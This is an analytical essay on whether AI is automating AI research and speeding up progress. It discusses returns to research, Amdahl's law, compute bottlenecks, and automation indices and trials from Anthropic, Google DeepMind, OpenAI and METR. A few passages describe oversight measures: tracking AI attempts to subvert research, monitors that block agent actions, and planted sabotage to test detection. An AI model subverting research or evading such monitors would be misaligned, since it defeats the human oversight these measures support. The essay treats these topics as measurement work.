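Cotra and Greenblatt set different thresholds for full automation. A company that has passed the 5% threshold has also passed the 25% threshold, and a company that has reached supremacy has passed both. The definitions of AGI have no such order. GPT-6 Astra got nearly full marks on games that test learning but failed more than half of a set of work tasks, and another system could do the reverse. So research automation is less vague than AGI, at least for people who define it by what would happen if the researchers left. They could still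 argue for years about whether research had been automated, but mostly because they lacked evidence.

Public announcements, though, are vague about automated AI research, as earlier ones were about AGI. On the day OpenAI announced its research intern, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noticed that the company was also talking about recursive self-improvement, and that one of its articles used the abbreviation RSI without explaining it. "I think it's their new AGI", he wrote.

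In October, FutureSearch noted that Google DeepMind had listed its Gemini 4 Argon model as below two thresholds, one for automating machine learning research and one for accelerating it. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's announcement, because the companies were describing different models and milestones. But someone following the news could easily think they were giving opposite answers to the same question, and precise definitions can prevent that confusion only if companies use them.

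## Whether automated research would speed up AI progress

People want to track research automation mainly because they expect it to speed up AI progress. If it didn't, a lab that no longer needed its researchers would save a lot of money, but few people outside the lab would need to prepare for the change.

The speed-up would come from a feedback loop in which AI does research that produces better AI, which then does more research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, concentrates on software, which covers better training methods, better data, and code that runs the same model on fewer chips. A lab can put an improved model to work on the next one almost at once, whereas better chips usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction. The paper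 therefore examines how far AI could speed up its own development with roughly the chips a lab already has.

The first effect would be a much larger workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and even a tenth of that would far exceed the thousands that frontier companies employ. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for customers.

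I. J. Good was sure that this loop would lead to an intelligence explosion, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it might not. Each improvement could be harder to find than the last, so progress could gradually slow even with a workforce of millions.

### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

In a simple model, AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas also get harder to find. Economists describe how quickly this happens with a number called r, the returns to research effort. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, software efficiency doubles r times.

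If r = 1.5, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59, for efficiency to double. Each doubling therefore needs 1.59 times as much work as the one before. But the workforce is now twice as large, so it finishes in 1.59/2, or 79%, of the time. If the first doubling took 6 months, the second takes 4.8 and the third 3.8.

With r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much work as the last, but the workforce has only doubled, so the doublings take longer and longer: 6 months, then 8.1, then 10.9. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

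| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 8.1 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Third | 10.9 | 6 | 3.8 |
| Fourth | 14.6 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Fifth | 19.7 | 6 | 2.4 |
| **Total for a 32-fold gain** | **59 months** | **30 months** | **20 months** |

Progress can still be substantial when the value is below 1, although it slows over time. Efficiency in the left-hand column grows 32-fold in about five years, and the arrival of millions of AI researchers could greatly shorten even the first doubling.

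If the pattern in the right-hand column continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 29 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that models of this kind break down at the extreme, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chip speed is limited. At some point r must fall below 1, and nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

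### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and progress would accelerate at any value above 1. However, the 90% ranges are wide. One goes from 0.38 to 2.7, and only one of the three, from 1.07 to 3.2, is entirely above 1.

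Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed near the central estimates and nothing else slowed progress. Their calculation starts from recent estimates that software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months.

The result also depends on how much a bigger workforce helps. In the estimates they use, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6. That seems high, given their warning that extra researchers duplicate each other's work. If doubling the workforce only doubled the pace, as in the simple model above, the same r would still produce the tenfold speed-up very quickly, in about 23 months instead of 17.

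The value of r is a bigger worry than this. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. The existing estimates also describe how efficiently labs train models, while the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how cheaply labs can run them. And economists have mostly tested these growth models where growth was a few per cent a year, far slower than it would be in an intelligence explosion.

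Labs were also buying far more chips during the period the estimates cover, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from hardware. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. If the number of chips stopped growing, discoveries like that might be worth much less, and r would be lower than the historical data suggest. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips, and might otherwise have found different ones.

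The value of r could be higher too, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also treat a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, even though a huge team of mediocre researchers might never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would. On this evidence, a value above 1 is quite plausible, but a forecast that depends on r being 1.5 rather than 0.9 is close to a guess.

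### Is the loop already strong enough?

AI progress could become self-sustaining before AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether this has happened, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that research effort and software efficiency have each been tripling every year, so doubling the effort doubles the efficiency. On past trends, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to make researchers productive enough to double research effort again, or roughly 15% more effort per point.

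They then estimated how much each point adds to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Doubling research effort would therefore produce a further increase of only about 50%, and the feedback loop would fade without more people or chips.

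The fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens this conclusion, and it comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think a point is worth more now than it was at the start. Their result is also very sensitive to the assumed growth in software efficiency. They assume threefold growth a year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold that covers every stage of training. Using that estimate in their formula lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. "Not yet" is still the best reading of the data, but it is uncertain.

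### What people still have to do

While people still do part of the research, that part can limit how much AI speeds up the whole project. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 of them ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could not exceed five times.

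In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though it warned that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Human code review had become a new bottleneck, and staff were producing far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

A bottleneck like this may not last. AI now also checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company found that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. If AI took over half of the 20 days in the example, the project's maximum speedup would rise from fivefold to tenfold.

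*When AI builds itself* goes further, arguing that even if Claude never becomes good at choosing research directions, a conservative reading of the evidence still implies "compounding acceleration", because people could spend most of their time on the small fraction of the work that sets direction. That conclusion is too strong. If people permanently kept 5% of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 20 times. That would be enormous, but as research approached the limit, better AI would add less and less speed, and the acceleration would stop compounding.

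*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models gains in AI efficiency separately from gains in capability. Efficiency lets the same chips do more of the work that AI can already do, while capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. A lab whose AI became very efficient but never learned new kinds of work would soon reach the limit set by Amdahl's law, whereas more capable AI would keep raising that limit.

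Amdahl's law may also be too strict, since a lab can sometimes make up for a slow step by doing more of something else. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) gives a more general formula for how much progress a fixed budget buys, in which the strength of the bottleneck can vary. At the strictest setting, the formula becomes Amdahl's law applied to costs. At a milder setting, AI that did 80% of the tasks at a tenth of the cost would speed up research by about 4.9 times instead of 3.6, and the upper limit, however cheap those tasks became, would be 25 times instead of 5. It isn't clear which setting fits AI research.

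Even if AI does speed up research, progress might come in bursts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. But code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast. They call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress surges while AI uses up the easy improvements and then stalls, unless AI has learned to make the harder ones too.

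### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. If a lab had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of them would be waiting to run an experiment. They could choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, but it's unclear how much that would speed up progress.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour and computing power can replace each other in AI research. When chips become cheaper compared with wages, a company will switch heavily towards chips if the two inputs are easy to substitute, but it can't switch much if research needs both in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu estimated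 the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when the inputs can readily replace each other and 0 when more of one is no use without more of the other.

Two ways of measuring computing power gave opposite answers. With the ordinary measure, the elasticity was 2.58, so many additional AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. But the largest models keep growing, and a lab would learn much less today from an experiment that was close to the frontier in 2020. When the measure was the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0. The price of computing had fallen relative to wages, but the price of a frontier experiment had risen faster than wages.

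If the elasticity is below 1, extra AI researchers eventually stop helping, and progress can explode only if each discovery makes the next one so much easier that human researchers alone could have set off the explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, the simple model is roughly right, and the outcome again depends on r.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because they rest on 27 data points, one per company per year, and the companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio would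 barely affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed a lot, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

More efficient software may leave the compute bottleneck in place. It reduces the compute an experiment needs, but if the lab also uses the more efficient software to train a larger frontier model, near-frontier experiments grow too. Small experiments are more promising. If a lab can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of the full size, it can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu note that a one-off gain like this doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, and whether it can is probably the most important open question about the compute bottleneck.

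Labs won't have a fixed number of chips, because better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more of them, although this loop is slower than the one through software. Time is a separate constraint. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more, which is already longer than the fifth doubling in the right-hand column of the table. Labs could partly get around this by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much either would help.

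### From faster researchers to faster progress

Forecasters disagree about how to convert labour acceleration into a speed-up in overall progress. The disagreement became public in April 2026, when Anthropic reported the fourfold productivity gain among its staff and estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. Ryan Greenblatt objected in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If the fourfold gain meant labour acceleration, Anthropic's estimate implied that labour would need to accelerate about 40x to double the pace of progress. Greenblatt puts the required acceleration at about 5x, and he understands the AI Futures Project's model to imply about 8x.

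Greenblatt estimates that the pace of software research is proportional to labour acceleration to the power of 0.55, multiplied by computing power for experiments to the power of 0.45. If employees worked four times as fast with the same chips, software research would go 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to software and one third to larger training runs, which the faster employees wouldn't affect, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). To double the pace of overall progress, software research would have to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labour acceleration of about 5.3x.

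He isn't sure of these numbers and considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how much the answer changes.

| Labour exponent | Share of progress from software | Labour acceleration needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Two thirds | 3.7x |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's estimate) | Two thirds | 5.3x |
| 0.55 | Half | 7.4x |
| 0.3 | Two thirds | 21x |
| 0.25 | Two thirds | 39x |

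Modest differences like these could easily produce the gap between 5x and 8x. Greenblatt describes his model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's, with somewhat different constants. Getting to 40x requires assuming that experiments matter much more than researchers, by a margin outside the range he finds plausible. Anthropic could be right about that, but it hadn't published the model behind its estimate.

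The same exponent also affects whether the loop can sustain itself. If doubling the AI workforce multiplies research effort by only 2^0.55, a 46% increase, because the number of chips stays the same, then r has to be above about 1.8, instead of 1, for progress to accelerate. Most of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would then be below that threshold.

The other explanation for the gap is that Anthropic's fourfold gain and Greenblatt's labour acceleration measure different things. Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with the model than they would have without AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. It says that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and that the true gain was probably somewhat lower. Greenblatt's measure covers everything employees do, including meetings and thinking, and his best guess for Anthropic was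 about 1.55x. Ten times that is around 15x, which is much closer to his threshold than the 40x implied by Anthropic's figure.

Productivity estimates can also overstate AI's value by counting work that wouldn't otherwise have been done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error at Anthropic, and an engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. An estimate of how long the company's current work would take without AI would include all four years. But Anthropic says the work wouldn't have happened without AI, so it was worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. Greenblatt adds that hiring four times as many people is much less useful than having the same people work four times as fast, because extra people can't shorten a chain of steps that depend on one another.

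Anthropic's risk assessments treat a doubling of the rate of AI progress as a danger threshold. An actual labour acceleration of 4x would bring the company most of the way to that threshold by Greenblatt's conversion, but only a small part of the way by the 40x conversion. An outsider who knew the exact labour acceleration at every lab still wouldn't know how worried to be without settling which conversion is right.

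### Why new evidence may not settle the argument

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants kept talking past each other because they had different ideas about how automation works.

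Some pictured AI's contribution growing from a 20% boost to tenfold, then a hundredfold and a thousandfold, with each gain helping to overcome the next obstacle. Others expected research to become increasingly automated but yield less and less, which is roughly what happens when r is below 1. A third view applied Amdahl's law, under which the parts of research that AI can't speed up limit the overall gain. In the fourth, the "expanding pie", researchers hand over their old tasks to AI but keep discovering that further progress needs something new that AI can't do yet. Progress might be very rapid, but people would remain central to it.

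Watching what happens inside AI companies may not settle whether progress will be rapid or will plateau. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect either outcome can explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. For example, AI models in 2025 struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would soon catch up.

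If AI automates a growing share of research tasks, people who expect fast progress will think the rest are likely to follow, but people who expect slow progress can reply that AI has taken the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and so will only reach the next obstacle sooner. Later results haven't settled this disagreement. GPT-6 Astra's results on computer use suggest that using a mouse and keyboard was a temporary obstacle, but a sceptic can now count computer use among the easy tasks.

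The participants still wanted more data, including data on whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones. Such data would be more persuasive if both sides said beforehand what would change their minds, as Arvind Narayanan did in his debate with Ajeya Cotra.

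## How far AI research is automated, and how it is measured

When Chan and colleagues published *Measuring AI R&D Automation* in March 2026, most of the data on how far AI research was automated came from benchmarks, and AI's scores were rising quickly. In one benchmark, AI systems must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later, according to Anthropic.

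A score like that is evidence that AI could do part of a researcher's job. It doesn't show whether anyone at a lab has handed that part over to AI, or whether research goes faster as a result. Real research has unclear goals and messy feedback, and it can run for months across several projects. Chan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores can show that we are getting closer to automated research, but perhaps not how far away it is. Most of the benchmarks they found test software engineering, so they miss the work of deciding what to study. Toner and colleagues had already reported that participants in the CSET workshop thought the existing evidence was insufficient.

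Chan and colleagues therefore proposed 14 metrics, of which benchmarks are only one. The table groups some of them by what they track.

| What the metrics track | Examples |
|---|---|
| Extent of automation | How researchers spend their time; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; number of researchers; computing's share of research spending |
| Pace of AI progress | Computing power needed to reach a fixed score; gains on safety research tasks compared with capabilities research tasks |
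| Oversight | Defects in AI's work; AI's attempts to subvert real research; share of planted sabotage that monitoring catches |

To find out how researchers spend their time, a company would install software that uses AI to classify the activity on each person's screen. The software would separate writing code and designing experiments from instructing an agent or checking its output, and report the average share of time spent on each. If researchers moved from writing code to checking it, that would be strong evidence of automation in practice. But the software can't detect someone thinking about a problem on the way home, and the shares could also change because the company changed its priorities.

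Computing efficiency is a more direct measure of progress. If a lab needed 100 units of computing power to reach a certain score last year and needs 50 this year, its efficiency has doubled. If AI were finding better methods faster, efficiency should improve at a faster rate, and that rate should stay high. But we can't tell from this measure whether people or AI found the methods. Efficiency can also improve when a lab's best score doesn't. A lab could need less computing power every year to score 50% while its best score stayed at 75%.

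To measure oversight, a company could randomly sample AI's work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, and record how carefully a person had checked each sample, what was wrong with it and when somebody noticed. If defects became more common while the checking stayed equally thorough, AI's work would need more oversight. This method works better for code than for scientific analysis, where reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect and may not discover one until years later.

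Counting researchers could easily mislead, although it sounds simpler than any of these measures. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because each person can do more with AI's help. A lab that was automating its research quickly might therefore keep adding researchers until shortly before it no longer needed any.

### How much of the work AI does

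Anthropic published an index of its own automation on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. The index appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. It collected about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the results on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

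In August, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's research, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" is level 4 on the scale, where people mainly supervise. More than 90% of the research was at level 3, "collaborates", or above, and none was at level 5, full autonomy. So roughly two thirds was at level 3, with people still closely involved.

The striking rise from under 1% to 26% in six months counts tasks that reached level 4. If many tasks were just below that level in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all up to it at about the same time. The word "leads" also suggests more than the scale requires. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, says that when AI moves from collaborating to leading, it makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But on this scale, an AI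 can lead the task of cleaning a dataset by doing nearly all the work, without deciding anything about the direction of research.

#### Weights and ratings

Any figure like 26% depends on how each type of task is weighted. Suppose a company has 100 types of research task and AI leads 26 of them. If those 26 used to take up only 10% of researchers' time, AI leads 26% of the task types but 10% of the work measured in hours. If the other 74 include choosing which experiments to fund, AI's share of the decisions that determine progress could be smaller still. An index weighted by hours could differ a lot from one weighted by importance. It would help if companies published both.

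A sample of documents may also contain too much of the work AI does well, because agents leave a written trace of almost everything they do, while two people can settle a research question over lunch and never write it down. A list of tasks from July will also miss new kinds of work that researchers take on later, which matters if the "expanding pie" view from the CSET workshop is right.

Using Claude to rate Claude's contribution is an obvious weakness. A separate judge rates the evidence, so the model that gathered it doesn't rate its own work, but both models could misjudge in the same way how much an engineer did before the agent started. It isn't clear whether that would make the index too high or too low. Anthropic could find out by asking engineers to rate a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. A constant bias would distort the level of the index more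 than its trend, if the same model judged both months.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, who would monitor metrics like these with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

Anthropic's figures on oversight need the same kind of check. In August one system examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination, of which around 50 go to people. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well, or that the system misses most of what they do wrong. Planting sabotage, one of the tests that Chan and colleagues propose, would help to show which, because the company would know how many attempts there were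 to catch.

#### Google's code

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that some components of AI research at Google DeepMind were becoming automated but that people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Both can be true because an engineer can decide what a change should do, let AI write all the code and then correct the result.

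The other 12% or so of Google's changes apparently needed no such help, whereas Anthropic found no research work at level 5. These figures don't show which company is ahead, because they measure different units of work. Software can update a version number in thousands of files without human involvement long before AI can take over a whole category of research.

### Whether AI makes researchers faster

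A company can automate a lot of work without getting much more research done. Anthropic reported in June that code per engineer had risen eightfold. By the third quarter the increase was more than 45-fold, according to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026), Infobae's report on the company's securities filing. Even the highest estimates of how much Anthropic's research has sped up are lower than that.

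Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used the eightfold figure to think about how much faster research had become. He started from the idea that faster coding can increase the output of code only so far if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose engineers used to split their time equally between code and everything else, and each finished piece of research needs a fixed amount of both. If writing code took no time, engineers would spend all their hours on everything else, finish twice as much research, and need twice as much code. The output of code could therefore double, but it could not rise eightfold.

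The amount of code did rise eightfold, so something in that picture must be wrong. Engineers may be using code that is now easy to produce to replace other work, for example by running twenty quick tests instead of thinking for a week about which one to run. Or much of the extra code may be less valuable than what they wrote before. A commenter on Kwa's post described a version of this in which a team tries more product ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. At the least, the amount of code is a poor measure of research.

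#### Asking the staff

Companies can also ask researchers how much AI helps them. Anthropic did so for its risk report of February 2026, but METR (2026) found that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was too small, the answer options weren't detailed enough, and Anthropic's framing of the questions could have affected the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report that the model it assessed was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since.

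Staff have since reported much larger gains. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that the April survey found a fourfold increase in output, and that by the autumn Anthropic's staff were informally reporting about twelvefold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the recent pace of Anthropic's progress suggests a gain of about tenfold, though she calls her estimate very uncertain. It is mildly reassuring that her estimate is close to the staff's, but her method could also have produced a number half as large, and the staff could be wrong.

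#### METR's trials

Developers have badly misjudged how much AI speeds up their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer on the tasks for which they could use AI.

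METR began a second round of the trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, and published the results in February 2026. This time developers seemed to work faster with AI. Those from the first trial needed about 18% less time and new recruits about 4% less, but both results were also consistent with no effect. The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses the new data as part of METR's work on measuring how much AI accelerates AI research.

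METR considered the second round unreliable and thought the real benefit was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted its help. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. Some developers now ran several agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long each task took.

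The trials are still the best evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, but we can't infer from them how much it helps Anthropic's researchers in late 2026, who do different work with AI that is more than a year newer. Future trials will also face a problem that appeared in the second round. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people who will work without it, and those who agree are probably the ones who benefit from it least.

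### Whether models are improving faster

If AI speeds up research substantially, better models should eventually start arriving faster. METR's time horizons are a popular way to check whether this is happening. METR times skilled people on many tasks and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

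METR can measure a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, only if some of the tasks are too hard for the model. If the model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR has to guess where its success rate would fall to 50%. To keep up with better models, METR revised its tasks in early 2026. The new set, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. But it soon found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

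In METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks are expensive to create because METR needs to know how long a skilled person takes to complete them, so someone has to spend a month on a month-long task.

Figures at an 80% success rate are easier to measure because they are lower, but they go out of date quickly. Huxiu gives about 70 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, the same figure that Chan and colleagues gave in March for the most advanced model at the time. Astra is far more capable than the models of early 2026, so Huxiu may have repeated an old number.

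#### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR also looked for a speed-up inside Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks.

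The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 scores had risen at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

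In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says that progress in public models alone could look normal apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. He thinks unreleased internal models rule out that reading. The result surprised some well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of labour acceleration are among the most careful available. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

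*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up in AI progress. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the additional 0.9.

The timing doesn't quite fit this explanation, because progress picked up in October 2025 but Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research four months later. METR says that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Claude could also have sped up a lot of work without leading it, since a model that fixes an engineer's code in seconds is useful at level 2 or 3. The share of tasks that AI leads may therefore be the wrong part of Anthropic's index to compare with the pace of progress.

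Outsiders can't easily assess the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Because METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to share its main conclusions about risk, the finding deserves more weight than a company's report on itself, though readers still have to take much of it on trust.

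The acceleration may also be limited to certain fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, all focused mainly on programming and mathematics. Labs have targeted these fields, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on another test, in which models had no external tools, but it had too little data to be sure. The rate of progress could have doubled in programming while barely changing in fields where experts must judge the answers.

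#### A steady slope at Google DeepMind

Google's safety report, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. Decrypt reports that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the lab credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

That explanation is plausible. One model scoring above the trend is weak evidence that the trend has become steeper, and a lab that trains a model on more chips should expect a better model. But METR also saw scores rise above an earlier trend at Anthropic, and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Comparing the two judgements requires knowing how far above the trend Google expected Argon to score, given its additional resources. If that forecast matched Argon's actual score, the additional resources would be enough to explain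 the gap, without any contribution from automation.

Even a steady slope would be hard to interpret, because points on a capability index have no fixed size the way metres do. A rise from 140 to 150 may not represent the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160, depending on which benchmarks are in the index and how the lab combines them. An index that ranks models correctly could still show accelerating progress as a straight line, or steady progress as a curve. The same caution applies to Anthropic's figure of 1.9.

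In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He was using the term in a weak sense, for AI that helps build its successors.

Kavukcuoglu's statement and the October safety report could both be right. AI could be a major factor in gains that are no faster than before. A lab could also release models more often without improving them faster, by bringing out four small upgrades a year instead of two large ones. Or the situation may have changed, since the interview appeared the month after the report. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, so it is reasonable to give the report more weight for October and to treat the interview as a reason to ask for new figures.

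#### Loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published their pretraining loss over time, a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December with the equivalent curve for his company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss falls over time at both companies.

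Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the average over all tokens of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 8 would have a loss of about 2.08, and at 1 in 7 its loss would be about 1.95. Researchers also express loss as perplexity, which would be 8 and 7 in these cases.

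Loss avoids some of the problems with time horizons, because a lab can measure it without creating harder tasks. Kaplan writes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so if AI helped a lab double its progress in that stage, loss wouldn't change. Larger training runs also reduce loss, so even a sudden fall wouldn't show that AI had found a better method.

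### How automation can rise without faster progress

A lab could correctly report that AI writes most of its code and does a growing share of its research, even though its models are improving at the same rate as before. This can happen in several ways.

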